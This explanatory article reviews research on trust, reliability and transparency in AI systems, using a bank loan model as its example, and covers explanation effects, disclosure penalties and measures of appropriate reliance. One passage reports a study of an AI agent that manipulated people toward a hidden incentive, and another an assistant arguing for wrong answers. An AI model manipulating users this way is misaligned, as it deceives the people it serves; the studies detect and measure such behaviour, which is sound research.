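# Trust in AI Systems: What Transparency Can Show and How Reliability Is Demonstrated

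## What do trust, reliability and transparency mean for an AI system?

Trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does because they expect it to do what it should. Banks, hospitals, employers and public offices use AI systems to make or inform decisions about people, and many say people will trust these systems if they are transparent. Judging that claim requires distinguishing four things that people confuse in everyday speech: whether people trust a system, whether they act on its output, whether it works, and what anyone has disclosed about it.

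The example used throughout is a bank that buys a model from a software supplier. The model takes in an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and recommends approving or refusing a loan. A loan officer sees the recommendation and decides. The applicant, the officer, the bank, the supplier and the regulator that supervises the bank each have to decide whether to trust the model, and they stand to lose different things. The officer may approve someone who never repays. The applicant may be refused a loan that she would have repaid, or pay more interest than she should. The bank is usually called the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and the applicant is called a decision subject, a person about whom the system informs a decision.

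### Four terms that come apart

The definition of trust given above comes from research on organisations. Mayer and colleagues proposed in 1995 that to trust is to accept vulnerability to another party's actions in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be trusted in this sense, but most research on AI has adopted this definition or a similar one.

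A system or organisation is trustworthy if it has the properties that make trust deserved, whether or not anyone trusts it. Reliability is narrower. It is how consistently a system does what it should under the conditions in which people use it. A loan model that predicted repayment very well but leaked applicants' data would be reliable at its main task but untrustworthy with their data. Demonstrated reliability is reliability supported by tests or records that someone other than the developer could check.

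The level of reliability an AI system needs depends on its user. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) calls a system trustworthy in a given scenario when it meets the user's requirements for that scenario. In a medical example from *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025), a novice who wants better results than she could get alone might be satisfied with a diagnostic system that is 85 per cent accurate, while an expert might want 95 per cent.

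Researchers have not agreed on one list of properties that make an AI system trustworthy. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and compared them with the dimensions in an international standard on trustworthiness. Transparency came up in 21 of the papers and reliability in three. Some of that gap is probably due to vocabulary, since many authors write "accuracy" where an engineer might write "reliability". But 34 of the 43 papers described no explicit procedure for verifying or validating trustworthiness, which is harder to explain by word choice.

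Reliance means acting on a system's output. Other people can observe it, and it can occur without trust, as when the bank's rules require an officer to follow recommendations she doubts. The table gives one case from the loan example for each combination of trust and reliability.

| | The model is reliable | The model is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **The officer trusts it** | The model has predicted repayment well among the bank's customers for years, and the officer follows it. | The supplier built the model on data about salaried workers. It misjudges the self-employed applicants who now come to the branch, and the officer follows it all the same. |
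| **The officer does not trust it** | A borrower whom the model recommended defaulted in the officer's first week. She has overruled the model ever since, and her decisions are worse for it. | The officer has noticed that the model misjudges seasonal workers, and she decides their applications by hand. |

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The officer who decides the seasonal workers' applications herself makes neither error. Her distrust is useful because it lets the bank keep using an imperfect model where it works.

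### Trusting a model to keep a contract

The same officer may be willing to follow the model on salaried applicants, so the question of whether she "trusts the model" has no single answer. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) accounts for this by defining trust relative to a "contract", its term for any behaviour, stated or assumed, that a person expects of a model. A person trusts a model to keep a contract when she believes it can do so and accepts vulnerability to what it does. The model is trustworthy to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. Without perceived risk there is no trust, so the paper objects to experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task. In this account, distrust is more than the absence of trust, because the person believes that the model may break the contract and therefore does not accept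 the vulnerability.

The parties to a loan expect the model to fulfill different contracts. The officer expects it to predict repayment accurately, while the applicant expects it not to discriminate against her because of her race and to keep her data private. A model can fulfill one of these contracts and break another, and evidence about one may not show whether it fulfills the rest. Jacovi and colleagues therefore insist that anyone who discusses trust in an AI system should state which contract they mean.

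Jacovi and colleagues' approach also changes what it means to trust that a model is correct. Suppose half of all applicants are salaried and half self-employed, and the model is right about 80 per cent of the salaried and 20 per cent of the self-employed. Its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. An officer who knows only the overall figure has no use for the model, but one who knows the pattern can follow it for salaried applicants and ignore it for the others. She can anticipate when the model will be right, which Jacovi and colleagues consider the purpose of trust.

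### When trust is warranted

Now take a loan officer who trusts the model because its screen looks professional. The inference is not absurd. A supplier with a large budget can pay for a good interface and a good model, so across the market the two may well go together. But the interface does not make the predictions any better. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and they propose a test in three steps:

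1. Measure the person's trust in the model.
2. Change how trustworthy the model really is, for instance by handicapping it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure the person's trust again.

The more a user's trust changes when the model's reliability changes, the more of that trust was warranted. In the officer's case, the bank could replace the model with one that makes random recommendations and leave the screen unchanged. If she trusts the recommendations just as much after weeks of bad ones, her trust was in the screen. It would have been unwarranted even if the original model had been excellent. She would have avoided harm only by luck, and nothing would have alerted her when a later update made the model worse.

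This test separates warranted trust from calibrated trust, although some authors use the terms interchangeably. Calibrated trust tracks a system's actual trustworthiness. An officer who compared ten suppliers by their screens might have fairly well calibrated trust, because suppliers that can afford good screens tend to be able to afford good models. Her trust would still fail the test, because it would not change if a supplier replaced the model behind its screen.

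A change in the model can affect a person's trust only if she sees evidence of it, and that evidence can be slow to arrive. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn which borrowers default. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) show how much this evidence matters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In one of their experiments, people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chat assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer with some participants and for a wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question the participant had confidently answered correctly. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had been right all four times persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and the one that had been wrong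 all four times persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. When they did not learn the correct answers, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

### How evidence reaches the person who has to decide

Schlicker and colleagues' trustworthiness assessment model is a theoretical account of this process, adapted from psychological work on how people judge one another's character. They argue that nobody can observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues such as an accuracy figure, an error, an explanation or a logo. The resulting perception is accurate only if four conditions hold.

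The cues must be relevant, like a record of past predictions rather than an attractive screen design. They must also be available, but a supplier may keep its training data secret. The person must notice them, which she may fail to do if the figures are behind an inconspicuous link. Finally, she must use them correctly. An officer misuses a relevant cue if she reads that the model is "95 per cent accurate" overall and concludes that it is right about 95 per cent of self-employed applicants.

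Most people never examine a system themselves. The supplier tests the model and writes a summary, a certifier reads the summary and issues a label, the bank's managers see the label and endorse the product, and the officer hears the endorsement. Schlicker and colleagues call this second-hand evidence "secondary cues" and evidence from the system itself "primary cues". Secondary cues save a lot of work, but each reflects the standards of whoever produced it. A certifier may have checked the model's security but not whether it treats applicants equally, while the officer assumes the label covers both. Some secondary cues are false, and Schlicker and colleagues cite the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example.

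A person can therefore reason well and still be wrong. An officer who sensibly weighs all the evidence she has may trust a bad model because the supplier never shared the evidence that would have revealed its faults. Schlicker and colleagues warn against blaming people in her position for poorly calibrated trust when the remedy is to make better cues available.

### What people report and what they do

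Trust is a state of mind, so researchers usually measure it with questionnaires, in which respondents mark how far they agree with statements such as "I can trust the system". But Schlicker and colleagues point out that a widely used scale, published by Jian and colleagues in 2000, mixes statements about trust with statements about trustworthiness and familiarity with the system.

Reliance shows in behaviour, so researchers can measure it by experiment. Usually a person makes a decision alone, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. Researchers count how often the final decision agrees with the advice, or how often people switch after seeing it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people rely on AI appropriately, 20 of which used this kind of procedure. Simple counts of agreement can mislead, since a loan officer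 who would have approved the loan anyway has not relied on the AI. They also ignore whether the advice was right, so researchers have devised further measures that take this into account.

Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A person may think highly of a system simply because it tends to agree with her. Circumstances also affect whether people act on their trust. A loan officer with forty applications to clear by evening may follow a model she doubts, and one who trusts the model may still assess a very large loan herself because the stakes are high. The evidence is limited, though, because 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or online crowd workers, who had much less to lose than a loan officer does.

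In studies that measured both how people rated an AI and how much they relied on it, the two only partly matched. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that questionnaire scores correlated with following the AI's advice at r = 0.425, so they accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who never learned the correct answers rated the right and wrong assistants differently for deceptiveness, yet relied on them to a similar degree. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study in which information about an expert system helped people to judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

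People sometimes make more use of the source they trust less. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help, for fear of looking foolish. The same students doubted AI tools but used them constantly, because the tools were always available and did not judge. The interviews show that high usage figures are poor evidence that people trust a product, though eight interviews cannot establish how common this pattern is, and the students reported their own habits.

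### Four objects of transparency

Transparency means making information about a system, its decisions or its developer available to someone who can use it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) observes that it is the most widely cited principle in AI ethics and that there is little agreement about what it means. Much of the confusion comes from not saying what the information is about, and there are four main possibilities.

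| What the information is about | In the loan example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that AI is used | A notice tells the applicant that a model assessed her application. | Whether the model is any good |
| The reasons for one decision | A letter tells her that her short credit history counted most against her. | Whether those were the real reasons, and how often the model is wrong about other people |
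| The system's measured performance | A report shows how often the model's predictions came true, for each group of applicants. | Why the model recommended refusing this applicant |
| The developer's conduct | The supplier discloses what data it used, what tests it ran and what faults it knew about. | How well the model works at this particular bank |

Laws and surveys tend to group different things under transparency. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a guide to checking systems against the European Union's main AI law, treats explanations of outputs, notices that a person is dealing with AI, and documentation of models and data as a single transparency requirement. A bank could do very well on one of these and badly on another, for example by sending every applicant a clear letter of reasons without knowing how often its model is wrong.

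Different kinds of information about an AI system support different kinds of trust. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic trust. A person gains intrinsic trust by understanding how a model reasons and finding that this matches their own idea of how such a decision should be made. They gain extrinsic trust from the model's behaviour in tests or in use. The reasons for a credit decision, for example, can support only intrinsic trust, and only in someone who knows what good reasoning about credit looks like. Performance figures support extrinsic trust, which is in effect trust in whoever designed the test and chose its cases. Information about the developer's conduct supports trust in people, from which users may draw conclusions about the product.

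An applicant who knows only that a bank uses AI cannot tell why the model reached its decision or how reliable it has been. But if she does not know that a model assessed her, she can neither trust nor distrust it, and has no reason to ask about either.

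## Does transparency make people trust AI more?

People report slightly more trust in AI systems that explain their outputs, although controlled experiments support this less consistently than surveys do. But people usually trust someone less when told that the person used AI. Both findings concern reported trust, which is a poor guide to whether people follow a system's advice.

### How strongly explanation and trust go together

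The broadest summary of the research on explanations is *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for computer science papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust, and kept 90 studies from the 1,305 records they found. The pooled correlation between a system's explainability and its users' trust was 0.196 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

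Squaring the correlation of 0.196 gives the share of the variation in trust that explainability accounts for, which is 0.038, or about 4 per cent. The effect can also be shown by dividing systems into a more explainable half and a less explainable half. If both quantities follow bell curves, about 56 per cent of people using the more explainable half would report above-average trust, against 44 per cent of the others. That difference is real, but too small to predict what a particular loan officer will think of a particular model.

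The results also vary widely between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78 per cent, so about 78 per cent of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies and the rest is chance. They estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of them lie between 0.01 and 0.38. A bank that adds explanations to its loan model might therefore gain almost no trust, or about twice the average amount. The much narrower interval of 0.174 to 0.218 covers only the uncertainty in the average.

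Atf and Lewis did not test what distinguishes the studies with strong correlations from those with weak ones, which is what the bank would most want to know. They describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, but do not explain how they obtained correlations from these. They also report a second set of results for the same analysis, with a correlation of 0.194 and a test statistic that implies an interval more than twice as wide. These problems are a reason not to rely on the correlation to three decimal places, though none of them makes the relationship look strong. The search also left out journals outside computer science, and the paper mainly concerns systems that classify or predict, so its findings may not apply to chatbots.

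### Surveys and experiments give different answers

A correlation between transparency and trust cannot show that explanations cause trust. In many surveys, the same person rates how transparent a system seems and how much they trust it, so a loan officer who likes a model may rate it highly on both. Suppliers with good models also have more reason to reveal how they work, so a model's quality could explain both the openness and the trust. Researchers can avoid these problems by running experiments in which they choose at random who sees an explanation.

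In *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction*, Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 308,802 claims from 31,741 papers about people and AI. The effect of transparency on trust was the most common relationship in the collection, with 121 claims from 116 papers. The table compares the direction of these claims in uncontrolled studies, such as surveys, and in controlled experiments.

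| Type of study | Trust rose | Trust fell | No effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled observation | 94 | 7 | 2 | 103 |
| Controlled experiment | 8 | 0 | 6 | 14 |

Trust rose in 91 per cent of the uncontrolled claims and 57 per cent of the controlled ones. These percentages are based on counts of extracted claims, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one, and one paper can contribute several claims. Only fourteen claims were controlled, and some of the six null results among them may come from experiments with too few participants to detect a modest effect. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues do not explain the gap. Surveys that exaggerate the effect of transparency would produce such a gap, but the counts alone cannot establish that they do exaggerate it.

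Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite an experiment by Ha and colleagues in which people explored data with the help of AI suggestions. Trust did not differ significantly across four levels of transparency, whether the task was easy or hard.

Some of the positive experiments are also weak evidence. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), people played a loan-approval game. Their average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with a list of the most important factors and 4.22 with explanations they could question. This would be a very large effect, but the study had only 15 participants across four conditions. With fewer than four people per condition on average, one unusually enthusiastic person could have moved a group's average by half a point.

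Sunny's participants used two models, one about 90 per cent accurate and one deliberately damaged to be about 65 per cent accurate. Sunny reports that participants accepted even the damaged model more readily when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. If the result is repeated in a larger sample, some of the trust that explanations create is unwarranted.

### When more detail removes the gain

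An older experiment suggests that the amount of information and the outcome a person has just received both matter. The Living Library reports that the experiment followed an episode in a university course, where a professor named Nass used an algorithm to adjust students' marks because some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. Nass then emailed the class a full explanation of the algorithm, and more complaints arrived, some angrier than before.

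Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied the same problem in an online course where students graded one another's essays and an algorithm corrected the grades for harsh and lenient markers. According to WARC, a marketing research service, 103 students took part. One group saw little more than their grade. A second group also read a paragraph explaining how the algorithm worked. A third group saw that paragraph, the raw grades their classmates had given them and the adjustments that led to the final grade. All the students then answered four questions about whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and accurate, and whether they trusted their classmates to grade fairly.

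Students who received the grade they expected, or a better one, reported similar trust however much information they had seen. Those who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the explanatory paragraph. Showing them more detail, including the raw grades, removed this benefit. Kizilcec drew on research into procedural justice, which finds that people accept bad outcomes more easily when the process seems fair. The raw grades may have made the process seem less fair by giving students something to dispute, such as a classmate's mark that was higher than the final grade.

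The result is suggestive, but dividing 103 students by both condition and disappointment leaves small groups. The questions also mixed trust in the algorithm with trust in classmates. The experiment did not test whether the adjusted grades were more accurate, so it cannot show whether the students who regained their trust were right to.

### Telling people that someone used AI

Many transparency rules require only a notice that someone used AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments on how such notices affect trust. In all 13, participants placed less trust in people (such as supervisors, professors and analysts) or organisations (such as investment funds) that disclosed using AI than in those that did not. According to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, an article from the researchers' university, the experiments had more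 than 5,000 participants in total. The article reports that students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 per cent less.

Percentages like these depend on the scale participants used, so they are hard to compare across studies. A follow-up by the same researchers gives a standardised figure. Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter from the managing director dismissing a coworker. One group learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of 0.46 standard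 deviations.

If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had not heard about ChatGPT would report more trust about 63 per cent of the time. The effect is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.22, roughly as large as Atf and Lewis's average for explanations but in the opposite direction. The experiment had so few participants that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.87 standard deviations. Schilke and Reimann found the same pattern in a supplementary experiment, though a replication by the original team is weaker evidence than one by outsiders.

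All these experiments measure trust in the person or organisation that used AI, not trust in the AI itself. A warehouse worker could think that ChatGPT writes excellent letters and still think less of a director who used it to dismiss someone. The findings therefore do not contradict the research on explanations, where researchers ask people about the system itself.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy: disclosure makes a person's conduct seem less proper for the setting. For the follow-up, they asked 130 people to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had begun shortlisting job applicants with ChatGPT. Seventy-six had concerns. They wrote that this was insincere and not common practice, and that the acquaintance was avoiding her job. But the wording of the questions had steered them. In one question, Schilke and Reimann defined a type of legitimacy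 as conduct that people see as common practice, then asked how the acquaintance had violated it.

The warehouse experiment is better evidence for this account. Disclosure made the director seem less typical, less committed and less authentic, and lower ratings on these qualities were associated with lower trust. Schilke and Reimann think that people first sense something unusual, which leads them to question the director's effort and sincerity. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot confirm this order, because they measured the three perceptions but did not vary them separately.

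Ober reports that trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its work. According to *The transparency dilemma*, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It fell less among participants who liked technology and believed AI to be accurate, but it still fell.

Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the person disclosed it, but disclosure may still reduce trust more than silence does. Suppose exposure by someone else reduces trust one and a half times as much as disclosure. A person who cares only about being trusted would then do better to keep quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below two in three. Schilke and Reimann therefore argue that organisations that require disclosure should also enforce it, since otherwise the people who comply lose trust and the others avoid that loss.

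### How general the penalty is

Other researchers have found similar penalties, mostly in judgments of creative work. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped to write it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a study in which 565 people gave identical paintings lower ratings for beauty and meaning when they thought AI had made them. These studies measure how much people value a piece of work, not how willing they are to be vulnerable to whoever made it.

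The pattern has exceptions. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) summarises recent experiments that found penalties for news but effects in both directions for advertising. It adds that all the evidence it reviews comes from American, Dutch and British samples.

The most direct challenge comes from an experiment on news. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) showed 40 readers articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed version reduced trust scores and subscriptions. The sample may have been too small to detect a slight effect from the one-line version, so the experiment does not show that short notices are harmless. About two-thirds of the readers preferred the detailed version, which shows that people can want information that lowers their trust. Both kinds of disclosure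 also led readers to check the articles' sources more often, a sensible response when they are less sure of a text.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people were told and whom or what they were judging. After explaining a model's loan decision, researchers usually ask people how much they trust the model. But when people learn that someone used AI in their work, they judge that person. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study by Rae in which labelling a text as AI-assisted did not change readers' trust in its quality, although they thought its author was less qualified and had made less effort.

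Information about who developed a system can influence trust more than explanations of how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a digital tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of how the tool calculated the footprints made little difference to the residents. They trusted it largely because they believed it was made by researchers, not a profit-seeking company.

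The effect of transparency also depends on what people expect. In Kizilcec's experiment, an explanation increased trust only among students who were disappointed by their grade. This suggests that explaining loan decisions may increase trust more among applicants a bank refuses than among those it approves. Expectations also affect how people react to notices about AI use. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less in places where they believe human and AI work are mixed. If disclosing AI use reduces trust because that use seems unusual, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes routine, and Schilke and Reimann expect that it may.

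The reason given for using AI also makes a difference. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Li and Lu on news organisations that published AI-generated images. Readers responded better when the organisation said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. Even so, they trusted the organisation less than if it had published photographs.

Disclosure may lower trust because it reveals something bad. Schilke suggests something like this in Ober's article, saying that the benefit of openness can be smaller than the penalty for what it reveals. But *The transparency dilemma* reports that trust fell whether or not people already knew AI was involved, and when they already knew, disclosure revealed little. The 2026 follow-up suggests that mentioning AI draws attention to a practice people might otherwise have let pass and leads them to ask whether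 it was proper. Both explanations could be true. The experiments so far do not settle their relative importance, which matters to a bank deciding how prominent to make a notice.

### Why a fall in trust can be the right result

Suppose a bank's loan officer is considering ten loan models, each from a different supplier. She knows that six are reliable and four are not, but not which ones, so she gives each a 60 per cent chance of being reliable. Then every supplier publishes complete and honest test results. Her confidence rises to nearly 100 per cent for the six reliable models and falls to nearly zero for the other four. Her average confidence is still about 60 per cent, since (6 × 100 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 60.

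Her average trust would have risen only if she had been too pessimistic at first, and it would have fallen if she had been too optimistic. If the disclosures had increased her trust in all ten models, they would have misled her about four of them. Whether trust goes up is therefore the wrong test of a supplier's disclosures. Atf and Lewis quote a similar point from Rudin and colleagues, who write that models people can understand may also create distrust, because they let users work out whether trust is deserved.

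*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed the tactics of an AI agent that manipulated people in pursuit of a hidden incentive. Participants who had the interface changed their beliefs less than those who didn't. They also trusted the agent's good intentions less, rating them 3.51 on average against 5.02, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. This is nearly twice the effect in the warehouse experiment, and here the lower trust was deserved. Ratings of the agent's capability fell by less than ratings of its ethics, so participants seem to have distinguished its ability from its intentions.

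The warehouse case is harder to judge because it depends on what the workers wanted. If they wanted a clear and accurate letter, learning that ChatGPT had drafted it gave them little reason to trust the director less. It was more relevant to their trust if they wanted a director who takes care over dismissing someone, although they could not know how much time the director had spent on the decision itself.

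A justified loss of trust in one AI system can also spread too far. In the manipulation experiment, participants' trust in AI in general fell during the study, whether or not they had used the interface. They had good reason to distrust the agent that had tried to manipulate them, but much less reason to distrust systems built by other people for other purposes.

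## Does transparency help people follow AI only when it is right?

Explanations alone rarely help people follow AI only when it is right. In most experiments, they either change little or lead people to accept more of an AI's advice, including its mistakes. People are better at telling good advice from bad when they can easily check it, or when they have to form their own view before seeing it.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

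Reliance is appropriate when a person follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice because she can tell them apart. Raees and Papangelis trace this definition to Schemmer and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed two rates for measuring appropriate reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to the AI's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI's advice is wrong.

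Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications, then sees an AI model's recommendation for each and decides again. Her first decisions are right in 60 cases, and the model is right in 80.

| Who is right at first | Cases | What the officer does | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Keeps her decision | 50 |
| Only the model | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
| Only the officer | 10 | Holds firm in 3 | 3 |
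| Neither | 10 | Keeps her decision | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **77** |

Her relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 80 per cent, and her relative self-reliance is 3/10, or 30 per cent. With the model's help she makes 77 correct decisions, 17 more than she would alone but three fewer than the model would alone. If she had followed the model whenever it was right and never when it was wrong, she would have made 90.

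If *a* is her relative AI reliance and *s* her relative self-reliance, she makes 50 + 30*a* + 10*s* correct decisions. To beat the model she needs more than 80, so 3*a* + *s* must be greater than 3. If *a* were 80 per cent, *s* would have to be above 60 per cent, so she would have to keep her own decision in at least seven of the ten cases where only she was right.

She also shows little sign of knowing when to switch. She changed her mind in 31 of the 40 cases where she and the model disagreed. If she had picked those 31 cases at random, she would have made 75.5 correct decisions on average, only 1.5 fewer than she actually made.

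An older measure of over-reliance counts every case where the person's final decision matches a wrong recommendation. By that count, the officer over-relied in 17 of the 20 cases where the model was wrong, although in ten of them she had made the same mistake before she saw its advice. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used the older measure and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' rates, which makes results hard to compare.

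### Why the pair often does worse than the AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. These losses came mainly in tasks where people chose between options, as the loan officer does, while there tended to be gains in tasks where they created something. There also tended to be losses when the AI alone was better than the people alone, and gains when the people were better. Whether the AI gave explanations or showed its confidence made no significant difference.

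AI systems have improved much since those experiments. If the pattern still holds, adding a human reviewer will reduce accuracy in more tasks than it did then, although a bank may have other reasons to want one.

The gap between human and AI ability also distorted early research on explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies reporting that explanations improved people's decisions. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with AI, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When an AI is that much better than people, anything that makes them follow it more often raises their score, so such a study cannot show whether explanations help people notice the AI's mistakes.

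### Explanations as persuasion

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to either judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions right. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions. Participants who judged reviews could earn a bonus for high scores, but not by simply copying the AI.

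Seeing the AI's answer and confidence improved people's scores in all three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and 89 per cent with this help, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding explanations did not raise scores significantly, even when a human expert wrote them. With highlighted words as the explanation, the score on beer reviews was 88 per cent.

The averages hid opposite effects on the beer reviews and logic questions, where explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. An explanation that merely made the model more convincing would affect the loan officer in the same way. If her relative AI reliance rose from 80 to 90 per cent and her relative self-reliance fell from 30 to 10 per cent, she would make 50 + 27 + 1 = 78 correct decisions, only one more than before. But she would follow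 the model's wrong advice in nine of the ten cases where only she was right, up from seven.

The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

They also tried showing the case for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, as intended, but their scores did not improve significantly because people who doubted the advice still had to work out the right answer.

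### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Highlighted words are a poor way to check an AI's judgment of a beer review. If the AI highlights a positive opening sentence, a reader may stop there and miss the complaint at the end. To find the AI's mistake, she has to read the whole review, which she could have done without the highlights.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they gain from being right. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, mostly using mazes. The AI suggested an exit, which was sometimes wrong, and in some conditions it also drew its route as an explanation. Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where finding the exit unaided takes a lot of work but checking whether a drawn route crosses a wall takes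 little. Explanations made no clear difference in easy mazes, where people could check the answer without help. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

This account explains why the same kind of explanation can help in one task and fail in another. It also suggests that a bank could ask how long an officer would need to spot a wrong recommendation from its explanation. A list showing that income counted most does not help her much, but a link to the payslip from which the model took the income figure lets her check the figure at once.

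In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) used fact-checking, a task closer to ordinary work. They gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents the AI had based its verdict on. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another also saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

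Participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. Participants reported using the documents most. About 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked the links to outside websites offered in earlier studies. Having the documents on the same screen probably explains much of the difference.

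Explanations partly replaced this checking. Of the people without an explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent in the other two groups. The group without explanations still did no better, so explanations may have saved some effort without worsening results. But everyone in the experiment could read the evidence, so we can't tell how much the evidence itself helped. Choosing "more research" also had no drawback for participants, whereas a loan officer who asks for more documents delays the applicant and adds to her own work.

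Another approach is to show what would have changed the model's output. A counterfactual explanation might tell an applicant that the model would have recommended approval if her debts had been £2,000 lower. An interval counterfactual gives a range instead of a single value. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared both types with a list of important factors and with no explanation, in a study where 236 people estimated house prices. Those who saw intervals made more accurate estimates than those who saw no explanation, and later chose more often to let the AI make an estimate instead of making it themselves. The other two types of explanation had no significant effect.

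Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three types of explanation, although they call interval explanations superior. People who saw intervals were no better at predicting the AI's output. The extra reliance probably helped on average, since participants made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. But the experiment did not vary the AI's accuracy, so it cannot show whether people would have relied on a bad model just as readily. The effect on reliance also disappeared when three of the ten facts about a house were hidden.

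### Making people think first

If people over-rely on AI because checking takes effort, another remedy is to require that effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These three "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations, but did not eliminate it. They worked best for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A bank that chose software by its officers' preferences could therefore pick the version that leads to more mistakes.

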